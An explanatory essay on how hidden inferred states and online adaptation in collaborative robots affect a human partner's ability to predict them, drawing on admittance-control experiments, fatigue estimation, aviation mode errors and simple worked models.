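# Predictability in human-robot collaboration: what hidden robot states and online adaptation do to it

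## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

In human-robot collaboration, a person and a robot carry out the same task in the same space, at times through direct contact. Most of the physical examples come from manufacturing. In a typical one, a worker fits a heavy steel plate onto a frame by pushing on the plate while a robot arm carries its weight. The worker needs to know which way each push will move the plate, how fast it will go, and how soon it will stop once the pushing ends. A worker who misjudges the direction has to correct it, and could lose a finger by misjudging when the plate will stop.

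Haninger, Hegeler and Peternel (2021), in *Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Processes*, built this situation with a 16 kg plate, a large industrial robot and two sets of pins on which the plate could go. The robot ran admittance control, a method in which the robot measures the force on it and moves as if it had a chosen mass and damping. Along one axis, and with both forces counted in the direction of travel, the rule comes to

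M × acceleration + D × speed = worker's force + robot's own force

The default settings were a mass M of 12 kg and a damping D of 1,100 newton-seconds per metre. If the robot adds no force, these values imply that a steady push of 22 newtons (about the weight of two litres of water) moves the plate at 2 cm per second, and that the plate coasts for roughly a fifth of a millimetre after the worker lets go. Such a robot is sluggish, but a person can learn how it responds in minutes.

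The robot's own force complicates this, because the controller could add up to 20 newtons. At the same settings, that would raise the plate's speed from the worker's 2 cm per second to 3.8 if the robot pushed the same way, or reduce it to 0.2 if the robot pushed the other way. The robot could also keep the plate moving at 1.8 cm per second with nobody pushing. The amount and direction of its force depend partly on which set of pins the controller estimates to be the worker's goal, and the worker can't see that estimate directly.

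### Cobots and the ways of working beside one

A cobot is a robot arm built or equipped to work near people without a fence. Until fairly recently, factories kept industrial robots away from workers because their size and payload made them hazardous, as Aldinhas Ferreira and Fletcher recount in the preface to *The 21st Century Industrial Robot*. Without the fence, a person and a cobot may still only share a space while each does a separate job, and the person then mostly needs to know where the arm will be. They may also take turns on the same part. The person then needs to know when the robot's turn starts and ends, but neither has to respond to the other in mid-movement. *The role of haptic communication in dyadic collaborative object manipulation tasks* (2022) describes turn-taking as a common way to work around problems of observability, which arise when neither side can see everything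 it needs to know about the other.

When two partners move an object together, both act at once, and each push changes what the other feels. They can also communicate through the object. In the experiments in *The role of haptic communication*, participants coordinated and performed better when they had haptic feedback, meaning that they could feel the forces. Physical contact therefore makes prediction more urgent, but it also gives the person more information to predict from.

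This closest form of work was still uncommon in factories when Haninger and colleagues reported that most industrial uses of physical interaction were either workspace sharing with parallel tasks or offline teaching, in which a person moves the arm by hand to show it positions. It was also uncommon in research. *Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reserves the word collaboration for interdependent actions towards a shared goal, and observes that most studies of physical interaction had assumed either instruction, where the human's decisions govern the sequence, or cooperation.

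### Tools, collaborators and three problems of prediction

The most useful framework for these questions comes from *Robot Inference of Human States* (Haninger, 2022). It treats the person and the robot as two coupled dynamic systems and sorts existing work, largely on manufacturing tasks, by two design choices.

One choice is how to make the robot flexible. Treated as a tool, the robot responds to certain inputs. The plate-carrying arm with no force of its own is a tool in this sense, since it yields to the worker's push according to a fixed formula. The robot can instead be treated as a collaborator, which infers something about its partner and adapts its behaviour to it. The inference can be about something other than a goal. In Görür et al. (2021), for example, the robot estimates whether the person wants help at all and then decides whether to step in.

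Researchers disagree about whether a robot can be called a partner. Brinck and Balkenius (2018) argue in *Mutual Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction* that mutually adaptive interaction involves the robot as a partner rather than a tool. Aldinhas Ferreira and Fletcher reply in effect that a machine has no agency or free will, so any collaborative quality it has must come from its designers. For predictability, the important question is whether the robot's behaviour depends on an estimate of the person, whatever one calls the robot.

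The other choice is whether to set the design goal for the robot alone or for the coupled team of robot and worker. A designer can use a test bench to check a goal for the robot alone, for instance that the arm should feel like a 12 kg mass. Checking a team goal, such as getting the plate onto its pins with little strain on the worker's shoulder, takes more than a test of the robot alone. The two choices are independent, because a designer can tune a plain tool for the benefit of the team. The controller in the plate experiment combines inference with a team goal, because the function it minimises includes the force it predicts from the worker's hand.

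Haninger then asks about predictability at several points in design and deployment: whether the designer can predict how the team will perform, whether the human can predict what the robot will do, and how far anyone can model or learn the human's behaviour.

These problems make each other worse. A designer cannot predict the team without a model of the worker, and a worker who cannot predict the robot may push hesitantly or overcorrect, which makes the worker harder to model. In the plate experiment, Haninger and colleagues modeled the worker's force from three demonstrations per goal, recorded while the robot was passive. That model could be wrong during assembly, because a person may push differently when the robot is assisting, though the controller tries to keep the plate in regions where it has data.

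### The claim

Haninger's abstract gives predictability special attention without ranking it above other difficulties. When he and his co-authors explained in 2021 why physical collaboration had not spread further, they named safety, and then, as one of the key issues, the complexity of implementing flexible control. One can press the worry about predictability a good deal further than that, into a claim with three parts:

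- Poor predictability is the main obstacle to deploying human-robot collaboration.
- A robot that infers its partner's state is less predictable, because it acts on a variable that the partner cannot see.
- A robot that adapts during the work is less predictable still, because it keeps changing the behaviour that the partner has learned.

If the claim is right, a lot of current advice is wrong. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025) calls for future robots that anticipate needs and adapt in real time to each partner. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes the robot as an "intelligent decoder" of human state and intent, in a system that decides moment to moment who should lead. For industrial arms, *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots* (2024) suggests that sensing the partner's state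 and adapting the robot's movement to it might make the work more ergonomic and ultimately raise acceptance.

Of Haninger's problems, these proposals address the robot's difficulty in predicting the human. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* calls for models that forecast a person's motion and force under each action the robot might take, with estimates of uncertainty. Such forecasts would help the human predict the robot only if the robot used them to choose actions that people find easy to read, which is a separate design goal.

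The three parts of the claim need different evidence, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true. Calling something the main obstacle compares it with other obstacles, so the evidence has to come from factories, where cost, safety approval and programming effort could each be the main obstacle instead. A laboratory finding that people mispredict a robot cannot settle that comparison.

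The strength of the objection to inference depends on how hidden the inferred state is. A worker who feels the robot pull the plate to the right learns something about the controller's estimate. A robot with a good estimate may also do what its partner wants, in which case "it will help me get there" may be all the prediction the partner needs. In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2018) found that people preferred a robot that inferred their next goal and replanned over one that did not adapt to them. Preference is not a measure of predictability, but the result is evidence against any simple argument that users will reject a robot because its inference is hidden.

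How adaptation affects predictability depends mainly on how fast the robot changes and whether its behavior settles. A robot that changes slowly and then settles may give its partner time to relearn its behavior. If it changes as fast as the partner does, in response to the partner's attempts to learn, the partner may have nothing stable to learn.

### Predictability, legibility and transparency

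Predictability is how well the human partner can tell, from what they can observe, what the robot will do next. The limit to what the partner can observe matters because an engineer with a live log of the controller might forecast every movement of the plate while the worker holding the plate could not.

Legibility is how quickly an observer can tell the robot's goal from its motion. Transparency is broader: it is how much the robot's behaviour or display reveals about its internal state, which may include more than a goal. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) includes the robot's utility (what it is trying to maximise) and its level of uncertainty among the things a person might infer from its actions.

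Suppose the arm now carries the plate by itself towards the right-hand of two neighbouring sets of pins, while the worker waits to do the final fitting. If the arm travels in a straight line, its motion is predictable, because a worker who already knows the destination sees what they expected. The motion is not very legible, however, because the first half of the line could lead to either set. If the arm instead swings out to the right before coming in, a worker who does not know the destination can tell it early, but one who does know it wonders what the detour is for. A lamp that shows the chosen set of pins would make the goal transparent without altering the motion, but it would not show how fast the plate will come or where it will slow down.

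*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) modeled the two kinds of inference mathematically and confirmed by experiment that predictability and legibility can contradict each other. *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) later studied people working with a robot and found that legible motion led to more fluent collaboration than predictable motion did. It also found that motion planned only to do the job, without considering what the partner could infer, could harm coordination.

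In this line of work, "predictable" motion means motion that matches what a person expects *given a known goal*. A worker who does not know the goal cannot make that prediction. A legible movement may well make the robot more predictable to that worker in the wider sense, because it reveals the goal. The finding that the more "predictable" robot was the worse partner therefore counts against straight-line motion where goals are uncertain, but it does not show that people can work with a robot without knowing what it will do next.

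The narrow sense is still useful. *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018) extends it from single movements to whole sequences of actions. A plan is t-predictable if a person who knows the robot's overall goal and has watched its first t actions can infer the remaining ones. In an online study, participants were significantly better at anticipating the order of the remaining actions when the robot had planned for t-predictability. A designer can therefore optimise predictability, at least for a robot whose goal is known and does not depend on a guess about its partner.

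### Inference and adaptation

The claim distinguishes inference, in which a robot's estimate changes quickly under a fixed rule, from adaptation, in which the rule itself changes. Writers on robotics often use "adaptive" for both, applying it to any robot that adjusts to a person.

The plate experiment is a case of inference. After each force reading, the controller multiplies its belief in each goal by the likelihood of that reading under that goal, then rescales the beliefs so that they sum to one. Suppose every reading is three times as likely if the worker is heading for the right-hand pins. A belief in that goal that starts at 50% then rises to 75%, 90% and 96% in three readings, and the system updates fifty times a second. In practice, Haninger and colleagues found the raw likelihoods noisy and substituted a smoother score based largely on the direction of the push. The controller plans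 small forces when the belief is evenly split, and plans to move more to the right when the belief in that goal is 95%. It can therefore give different amounts of help for the same push at the same point, even though the models of the worker's force, the weights in the cost function and the update formula stay as they were at set-up.

*Adaptable Human Intention and Trajectory Prediction for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019) goes further. Its system learns a prediction model from demonstrations, then keeps revising the model's parameters during the work to fit the current worker. Two identical movements by the worker, an hour apart, can therefore lead to different forecasts even if everything else about the situation is the same, because the function from movement to forecast has changed. In the plate task, the equivalent would be a robot that lowered its damping from 1,100 to 600 as the worker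 gained experience. The same push of 22 newtons would then produce a speed of 3.7 cm per second instead of 2.

The distinction between a change in hidden state and a change of rule is not always clear. In *Model Predictive Impedance Control with Gaussian Processes for Human and Environment Interaction*, Haninger, Hegeler and Peternel (2022) let the controller alter the robot's impedance (its stiffness, damping and inertia) during the task. They call this adaptation, as most of the field does, but it fails the stricter test because a fixed optimisation chooses the impedance from the current belief and situation. Haninger, Hegeler and Peternel also list physical fatigue, cognitive stress and preferences among the human states that robots can estimate. If an estimate of fatigue drifted over a whole shift, it would feel to the worker much like a change of rule. One could even describe every adaptive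 robot as a fixed rule with a very large hidden state, since the learning algorithm usually stays the same.

The distinction still matters because it affects what a worker can learn. Under a fixed rule, the same combinations of belief, position and push recur, so a worker with enough practice and enough clues to the belief could in principle learn the robot's response to each. If the robot adapts, a response the worker has learned may never recur.

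The looser usage also makes evidence harder to interpret. Karbouj, Al Rashwany and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Behavior of Collaborative Robots*, tested how well 40 participants could anticipate the adaptive behaviour of an assembly robot. Participants' expectations matched the robot's actual adaptations only 49% of the time on average, and previous experience with robots brought a relative improvement of just 20%. This is poor for an assembly partner and supports the general worry. But the study uses "adaptive behaviour" for robots that dynamically adjust to their partners' behaviour and needs, which can happen through a hidden estimate, a changing rule or both, so a designer cannot tell from the 49% alone which of them to remove.

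## How an inferred human state becomes a hidden robot variable

In theory, one can separate the effect of a hidden estimate from that of a changing rule by holding the robot's rule fixed while it estimates something about its partner, then working out how the estimate alone affects the partner's predictions.

### From the push to the motion

It helps to begin with a robot that estimates nothing. In the coupled-systems view of Haninger, the robot's next movement depends on its own present state and on what the person does to it. For a passive arm under admittance control, the state is its position x and speed v, and the person contributes a force f:

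next motion = F(x, v, f)

The worker sees x and v and feels f, and can predict what the arm will do after learning the function F, even if F is quite complicated. In a rail-assembly task, for example, Haninger and colleagues' 2022 controller raised the arm's damping near the rail in the directions that hardly varied between demonstrations, and kept it low along the rail, where the target position varied. A worker can see the rail and learn where the arm will become harder to move.

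An inferred human state adds a second equation. Call the estimate b:

next motion = F(x, v, f, b)

next b = G(b, x, f)

Each value of b depends on the one before it. If one substitutes backwards, the earlier values drop out one at a time, until b depends only on its starting value and on every position and force since the task began. The plate-carrying controller of Haninger, Hegeler and Peternel (2021) has this form. After t force readings, its belief in goal n is proportional to

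starting belief in n × p(f₁ | x₁, n) × p(f₂ | x₂, n) × … × p(fₜ | xₜ, n)

where each p is the probability of that force at that position if the worker were heading for goal n. Two workers could therefore hold the plate in the same place, at the same speed, and push equally hard, and feel it move differently because of what each of them did in the preceding seconds.

How much past interaction affects the robot's current belief depends on whether the design sets a minimum probability for each goal. Haninger and colleagues don't let the belief in any goal fall below about one in a million. Suppose a goal is at that minimum, and each new reading is three times as likely under it as under the favoured goal. The two goals become equally probable after 13 readings, or about a quarter of a second at fifty updates a second. Without the minimum, undoing the effect of a minute of consistent pushing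 one way would take another minute of equally clear pushing the other way.

The worker was present for the whole history and could in principle compute b if they knew G. But this would require multiplying fifty likelihoods a second while fitting a steel plate, which a person with ordinary memory and attention cannot do. The estimate is therefore hidden in practice, even though no information has been withheld.

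### An illustrative arm with variable damping

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a light arm has damping of 20 + 80b newton-seconds per metre, where b is the robot's belief that the person wants fine positioning. This design is sensible because heavy damping steadies a careful placement and light damping makes it easy to carry a part across the cell. As with the plate, steady speed is force divided by damping when the robot adds no force of its own. If the arm behaves like a 10 kg mass, then after the worker lets go it coasts a distance equal to mass times speed divided by damping.

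| Belief b | Damping (N·s/m) | Steady speed under a 20 N push | Coasting distance after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1.0 m/s | 50 cm |
| 0.5 | 60 | 0.33 m/s | 5.6 cm |
| 1 | 100 | 0.2 m/s | 2 cm |

The speed varies by a factor of 5, but the coasting distance varies by a factor of 25 because it depends on the inverse square of the damping. Someone whose other hand is near the fixture probably needs to predict the coasting distance more than the speed.

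The arm's response to a push also depends on the person's earlier movements. In this example, the robot starts with a probability b of 0.5 that the person wants fine positioning. One worker makes small, slow corrections, each twice as likely from someone who wants fine positioning, and after four readings b is 0.94. Another makes long sweeps, and four readings that are each half as likely under fine positioning lower b to 0.06. When both then push with 20 N from the same spot, the arm settles at 0.21 m/s for the first worker and 0.81 m/s for the second.

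The robot also updates b from the push itself. If each reading of a firm push halves the odds of fine positioning, eight readings lower b from 0.94 to 0.06 while the worker is still pushing. As b falls, the speed towards which the arm is settling rises from 0.21 to 0.81 m/s, even though the worker's force is constant.

The worker would feel the damping and adjust, but late, because damping resists only motion that already exists. At the instant of pushing, a 10 kg arm accelerates at 2 metres per second squared whatever its damping. With b held fixed, after a tenth of a second the arm moves at 0.18 m/s if b is 0 and 0.13 m/s if b is 1, a difference that is easy to miss. After half a second the speeds are 0.63 and 0.20 m/s, which are easy to tell apart, but by then the lightly damped arm has travelled 18 cm instead of 8.

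### Measuring the loss

Information theory offers a way to put a number on what the hidden estimate costs the worker. Let A be the robot's next action, B its estimate, and O everything the worker can observe. The predictability lost to the estimate is the conditional mutual information

I(A; B | O) = H(A | O) − H(A | O, B)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, where a fair coin toss has one bit. H(A | O) is how uncertain a well-informed worker remains about the action, and H(A | O, B) is how uncertain the same worker would be if they could also read the estimate. The difference is the uncertainty that a perfect display of b would remove. It is zero if the estimate does not affect the action, or if the worker can already work out the estimate from what they observe.

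In the damping example, suppose b takes only the values 0, 0.5 and 1, equally often, and the worker cannot tell which one applies. The loss is then log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. A lamp that lights only when b is 1 reduces the average loss to 0.67 bits, because it identifies b a third of the time and leaves two equally likely values otherwise. Half a second into the push, the loss is close to zero because O then includes the feel of the moving arm. Anyone reporting the loss therefore has to state when the person needs the prediction.

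Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) define predictability differently in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*. They measure it as the average log-likelihood, per time step, of the robot's completed motion under the person's expectations, given the goal and context, so less surprising motions score higher. They suggest estimating those expectations from motions that people demonstrate or endorse, and from the moments when people step in to correct the robot. They acknowledge that these estimates are proxies and need checking against how predictable people find the robot.

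The two measures fit together if one scores the likelihood given only what the worker can observe. For a robot with a finite set of actions, the worker's average surprise in bits is then the sum of these terms:

average surprise = I(A; B | O) + H(A | O, B) + cost of the worker's mistaken expectations

The middle term is the randomness in the robot's actions that would remain even if the person knew the estimate. Practice can reduce only the person's mistaken expectations. Steadier control reduces the randomness, and showing b to the person or making the action depend less on b reduces the mutual information. A designer cannot identify which of these is the problem from a likelihood score alone. For example, a robot that follows a strange but fixed rule would score badly with a newcomer even though it has no hidden state.

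Bits also don't measure consequences. An even chance between 0.20 and 0.21 m/s is one bit of uncertainty, and so is an even chance between a plate that stops and one that crushes a finger. Hidden information doesn't always make a team worse at its task. In a block-stacking experiment in *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (2023), people earned higher rewards with the opaque version of a robot arm.

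### People know their own intent

One objection is that the worker already knows where the plate is going, so if the robot has inferred that goal correctly, b contains nothing new to the worker and is not hidden. In the formula, the worker's goal belongs in O, and if B always equals that goal, the mutual information is zero.

This is right, and it may help to explain why goal inference improved both measured and perceived team performance for Liu and colleagues. But it depends on the inference being correct. Suppose that there are two equally likely goals, that the robot has a distinct response to each, and that its inference is right with the same probability for both. The worker knows the goal and has learned both responses, but cannot tell whether the robot has got it right this time. The remaining uncertainty, for accuracy p, is

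−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

| Accuracy of the inference | Wrong responses | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 0.08 bits |
| 95% | 1 in 20 | 0.29 bits |
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 0.47 bits |
| 80% | 1 in 5 | 0.72 bits |
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 1 bit |

A worker who did not know the goal would face one bit of uncertainty in every row. Knowing the goal removes 71% of that uncertainty when the robot's inference is right 95% of the time, but only 28% when it is right 80% of the time. Raising the accuracy from 80% to 95% eliminates three quarters of the wrong responses but only 60% of the remaining uncertainty.

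These figures assume that the worker can't predict when errors will occur. At the same average accuracy, a robot that errs mainly when the plate starts near the left-hand pins is easier to predict, because the worker can learn to expect errors there. On the other hand, the table treats each inference as right or wrong, while a real controller acts on degrees of belief. In the damping example, if the worker wants fine positioning, beliefs of 0.6 and 0.95 are both correct, but a 20 N push gives 0.29 m/s at 0.6 and 0.21 m/s at 0.95. The worker can't tell which speed to expect without knowing how confident the robot is.

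The worker's intention may also be missing from the robot's list. A controller that chooses between two sets of pins must divide its belief between them, even if the worker has stopped to turn the plate over and look for a scratch. Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis (2023), in *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration*, argue that any reasoning about human intentions has to oversimplify and will succeed only in part. They add that people adapt to whatever the robot does, so inferences quickly go out of date. They also note that "intention" in this literature can mean anything from a strategy to a choice of object. If the robot's variable is a strategy and the worker is thinking about which bolt comes next, knowing their own intention doesn't help the worker much in predicting the robot.

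The reply considerably narrows the claim about inference but does not refute it. The robot hides very little if the person has already formed an intention, the robot infers it with 99% accuracy from a short list that includes it, and the robot responds differently to each item on the list. Predictability falls as any of these conditions fails, and the loss is usually greatest at the start of a movement, before the robot has much evidence.

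### What the plate-carrying controller does with its belief

The controllers built by Haninger, Hegeler and Peternel show how such a belief affects a force that a person feels. The researchers model the worker with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that fits a smooth curve through a few examples and estimates the uncertainty at each point. They fitted a separate model of force against position for each goal, using 35 to 50 data points from the three demonstrations. They never entered the goal's coordinates, which are implicit in the data because people push less as they reach the goal and leave more readings there.

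The robot then uses model predictive control: it plans a short sequence of actions by optimisation, begins to carry it out, and plans again from wherever it has got to. In the hardware tests each plan covered six steps of a tenth of a second. The plan minimises

sum over the next steps, and over the goals n, of (belief in n) × (cost if n is the true goal)

The cost function includes the arm's speed, the force predicted from the worker, the uncertainty of both predictions and the robot's own effort. Earlier methods worked out an action for each goal and blended them according to belief. Haninger and colleagues instead look for one plan that does well on average over the goals, which is why the robot helps only weakly when its belief is evenly split. They showed this by computing two plans, changing only the robot's belief between them. The comparison clearly shows belief acting as a hidden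 variable, but only in planned trajectories. They did not test whether workers mispredicted the plate's motion.

Two features of the design affect how well a worker could follow the robot's belief. The smoother score that replaced the raw likelihoods responds more strongly to larger forces, so a worker who pushes gently gives the robot less evidence than one who pushes hard toward the same goal. The controller also does not distinguish the worker's force from forces in the environment. If the plate catches on a pin, the controller counts the knock as evidence about what the worker wants. This undermines the reply about self-knowledge, because the worker did not intend the knock. Haninger and colleagues say that contact tasks need care for this reason.

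In practice, they found that the system coped well with changes of goal and with being pushed off course. It typically brought the plate to within 2 cm and left the fine positioning to the person. A worker who holds the part through the last 2 cm has a chance to correct a wrong guess.

The 2022 version, with its variable damping, is closer to the invented example. In a test with two possible holes for a pair of pegs, the planned forces changed during the movement as the belief shifted. Other tests by Haninger and colleagues point to hidden variables unrelated to the person. When a limit on the predicted contact force took effect, the robot backed away from the surface it was approaching, typically because the optimiser could find no plan that met all its constraints. With a different constraint, it paused before contact so that the damping could rise. Someone standing beside the robot would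 see only the retreat or the pause. Pagliarani and colleagues note that hesitation in a robot may reflect caution, yielding, replanning or failure.

None of the cost terms rewards the robot for making its belief easy to read. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* describes research that explicitly adds such a reward, so that people can make correct inferences about the robot as it makes inferences about them. The paper treats the reward as a stopgap, since transparency should follow from solving the interaction problem well.

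### Fatigue, which the worker cannot check

When a robot infers its partner's goal, the partner can guess the inference relatively easily because they know their own goal. Hoffman and colleagues distinguish goals from other features that robots infer, including fatigue, stress, capability and trust. Workers' self-knowledge is much less useful for guessing what the robot has inferred about these.

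The fatigue controller of Peternel, Tsagarakis and colleagues (2017), in *Robot adaptation to human physical fatigue in human–robot co-manipulation*, begins as a follower. In one of its tasks a person and a robot arm pull a two-handed saw back and forth. Electrodes on the skin measure the activity of muscles at the front and back of the person's shoulder. The robot goes soft while the person pulls and stiffens to draw the saw back, and meanwhile it learns the movement. It also keeps a fatigue index V for each muscle, which runs from 0 to 1:

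- While muscle activity A is at or above a threshold, V rises at the rate (1 − V) × A / C.
- While activity is below the threshold, V falls at the rate V × R / C.

C is the muscle's capacity, R is a recovery rate that Peternel and colleagues set at 0.5, and A is the muscle's activity as a fraction of its activity in a maximal effort. When V for either muscle reaches a preset level, the robot stops learning and takes over the sawing stroke. The person then steadies the other end of the saw and recovers.

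V has the same structure as the belief over goals. It adds up past effort, so the robot can respond to the same pull by following in the first minute and leading in the fifth. Suppose that a worker can hold 20% activity for five minutes. The calibration formula used by Peternel and colleagues then gives C a value of about 12 seconds. If the takeover level were 0.5 (an assumed figure), steady work at 20% activity would trigger a takeover after 42 seconds, and work at 25% after 34. Workers may well know that they are getting tired, but they would struggle to notice a difference of five percentage points in one shoulder muscle. Small differences matter even more near the activity threshold, because V rises when activity is just above it and falls when activity is just below.

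The calibration connects the index V to discomfort the person feels. Peternel and colleagues asked each subject to hold a reference effort until it became uncomfortable, and computed C from the time that took. But a worker who felt discomfort at the end of a calibration trial can't tell from that what V is halfway through a cut.

Peternel, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *A Selective Muscle Fatigue Management Approach to Ergonomic Human-Robot Co-Manipulation*, made the estimate harder for a worker to verify. Their robot holds a workpiece while the person polishes or drills it. It measures the force at the person's hand and the angles of the arm, and a learned model converts these into forces in individual muscles. Several muscles act on each joint, so many combinations of muscle forces can produce the same torque. To train the model, Peternel and colleagues chose the combination that minimises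 the sum of squared muscle activations, a common assumption in biomechanics. The robot uses the estimated forces in a similar fatigue equation. It can then move the workpiece to a position where the person could work for longer, or turn it so that rested muscles take the load.

The worker sees only that the workpiece turns. The robot turns it because of a fatigue index for a muscle that may lie too deep for skin electrodes to reach, so the index is computed from an assumption about how the body distributes effort among muscles. If the robot infers the wrong goal, the worker can correct it by pushing the other way, but the worker has no comparable way to correct a wrong estimate of which muscle is tired.

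Fatigue estimates do not necessarily make a robot less predictable than goal estimates. To predict the robot, the worker needs to know its estimate, but not whether that estimate is correct. A bar showing V rising towards the takeover level would let even a worker who entirely disagreed with the estimate anticipate the takeover. Fatigue also builds up over many strokes, whereas a belief about a goal can reverse in a fraction of a second. Without a display, a worker who could narrow the takeover down to twenty equally likely strokes would face log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, of uncertainty about its timing, all resolved in one event. On most strokes, the prediction "same as last time" would be correct, which may be a hazard if the worker stops watching for the takeover.

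### Mode confusion in aircraft

Aviation had this problem long before cobots did. An autopilot has modes, discrete internal states that change what the same control does. A mode error is an action that fits one mode but is taken in another. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), Nadine Sarter and David Woods argued that such errors had become harder to avoid as automation grew. A simple device changes mode only when the user changes it, but an airliner's automation can also change mode by itself, for example on reaching a target altitude or to protect the aircraft from an unsafe speed. The pilot has to keep track of changes they did not command at that moment. This is the closest parallel to a robot whose estimate of a person's state shifts while that person is pushing on it.

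The accident most often cited is the crash near Strasbourg on 20 January 1992, in which an Airbus A320 flew into a mountainside on its approach, killing 87 of the 96 people aboard. One knob on the autopilot panel set the descent as either an angle or a vertical speed, depending on the mode. The display window showed an angle of 3.3 degrees as −3.3 and a vertical speed of 3,300 feet per minute as −33. At the aircraft's speed, a 3.3-degree angle would have meant a descent of roughly 800 feet per minute, but the aircraft descended at about 3,300.

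The French commission of inquiry considered it fairly probable that the crew had confused the modes or selected the wrong value, and highly unlikely that the panel had failed, but it did not establish with certainty why the descent was so steep. It also pointed to misunderstandings with air traffic control, a sudden peak in workload, and the crew's failure to notice a descent rate four times too high, although the instruments showed it. The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system.

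For collaborative robots, the accident is more useful as evidence about displays. The panel indicated the mode, and the number in the window differed between modes by a decimal point. If the crew did confuse the modes, they did so with this information in front of them. In the terms used earlier, the mode was part of O and the mutual information was zero, so the surprise would have come entirely from mistaken expectations. A lamp or a bar on a robot may therefore not solve the problem, particularly for a worker who is looking at the part.

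### A formal test for displays and user models

Before asking whether people notice a display, a designer can ask whether it would be enough for someone who noticed everything. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann set out a method for this in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002). It requires four descriptions:

- the machine, as a set of internal states and the events that move it from one to another
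- the task, as a grouping of those states into the classes that the user has to tell apart
- the interface, meaning which states and events the user can see
- the user's model, meaning what training or the manual has taught the user to expect

The analyst then runs the machine and the user's model side by side through every possible sequence of events. The display and the model fail if the model ever places the machine in the wrong class, omits a change the machine can make, or includes a change it cannot make. If none of these errors can occur, a user who follows the model can always tell what the machine is doing and what it will do next. Degani and Heymann applied the method to pilots' use of an airliner's autopilot and found situations in which a pilot could not anticipate from the display what the autopilot would do after the target altitude was changed.

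One can try the same test on the invented arm. Suppose the task requires the worker to tell a "quick" arm (b below 0.5) from a "slow" one (b of 0.5 or more). With no display, the arm fails because nothing keeps the worker's model in step with it. A lamp that is lit whenever the arm is slow would always show the worker the current class, but the arm would still fail because the worker couldn't always predict the next class. Suppose again that a firm push halves the odds of fine positioning at each reading. From b = 0.94, one reading lowers b to 0.89 and the lamp stays lit. From b = 0.6, one reading lowers b to 0.43 and the lamp goes out. The worker saw the same lamp and made the same push in both cases, so no model built from lamps and pushes can predict both outcomes.

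The test gives only a yes or no, whereas the mutual information gives a quantity. It also assumes that the user never misreads the display or forgets the model, and the Strasbourg crew may have done either. The test works on discrete states, so a continuous belief must be divided into classes first.

That restriction suggests a repair. The designer could allow the arm only two dampings, 100 and 20, have the lamp show which one is active, and let a new estimate take effect only after the worker has let go. Each push would then have one response, which the worker could predict from the lamp, and the arm would pass. However, a worker who carries a part across the cell and sets it down in a single movement would still have the lightly damped arm when placing it, which is when the estimate was supposed to help.

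## Why two learners can fail where one succeeds

A worker can learn a robot's fixed rule with practice, but online adaptation changes the rule. Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004) warned about this in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, an essay on software agents and automation in general. They say team members must be mutually predictable, because people can plan their own part of a closely shared job only if they can predict what the others will do. But they also note the irony that making agents more adaptable might make them less predictable. They suggest that the more a system adapts to its operator's working style, the more reluctant the operator may be to adapt in return, because the changes are confusing.

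Klein and colleagues also wanted agents to conform to operators' needs rather than the reverse, so they were not advising against adaptation altogether. They did not say how much adaptation is too much, but a model with two learning rates gives a rough estimate.

### Two partners correcting one error

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker guides a robot arm as it places parts, and that the parts at first land 10 mm too far to the right. After each placement, the worker aims further left by a fraction α of the miss, and the robot shifts its path left by a fraction β of it. The two corrections add up:

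next miss = (1 − α − β) × miss

If only the worker learns, the factor is 1 − α, and if only the robot learns, it is 1 − β. Misses shrink toward zero when the factor is between −1 and 1. A lone learner therefore converges at any rate between 0 and 2, but a pair converges only if the sum of their rates is below 2.

| Placement | One learner at 0.9 | Two learners at 0.9 | One learner at 1.1 | Two learners at 1.1 |
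|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 mm | 10 mm | 10 mm | 10 mm |
| 2 | 1 | −8 | −1 | −12 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 6.4 | 0.1 | 14.4 |
| 4 | 0.01 | −5.1 | −0.01 | −17.3 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 4.1 | 0.001 | 20.7 |

At a rate of 1.1, each learner alone over-corrects slightly and almost eliminates the miss in one correction. Together they apply 2.2 times the correction needed, so the miss changes sides and grows by 20% at every step. At a rate of 0.9, the pair still over-corrects, although neither learner would alone. The miss shrinks, but the pair needs eleven corrections to reduce it to 1 mm, while either learner alone would need one.

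When feedback is prompt, two partners who each correct less than the whole miss always converge, because their rates add up to less than 2. If each correction is instead based on the miss before the latest one, the limit on the sum falls to 1. Two learners with rates of 0.6 then diverge, although either would converge alone.

The guarantee also depends on both partners aiming at the same spot. Suppose the robot's camera is slightly misaligned, so that its target lies 1 mm to the right of the worker's, and both learn at a low rate of 0.2. The parts soon settle halfway between the two targets. The worker still sees a miss of 0.5 mm and aims another 0.1 mm to the left each time, while the robot sees the opposite miss and shifts 0.1 mm to the right. After a hundred placements, each has moved about 10 mm further against the other, but the parts are still landing in the same place, so someone who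 checked only the parts would think the team had stopped learning.

### What the person ends up learning

When the partners agree on the target, the worker's total correction is α times the sum of all the misses, and the robot's is β times the same sum. If both start from zero and the pair converges, the worker supplies α/(α + β) of the final correction. The same person doing the same task will therefore learn a different correction if the robot learns at a different rate.

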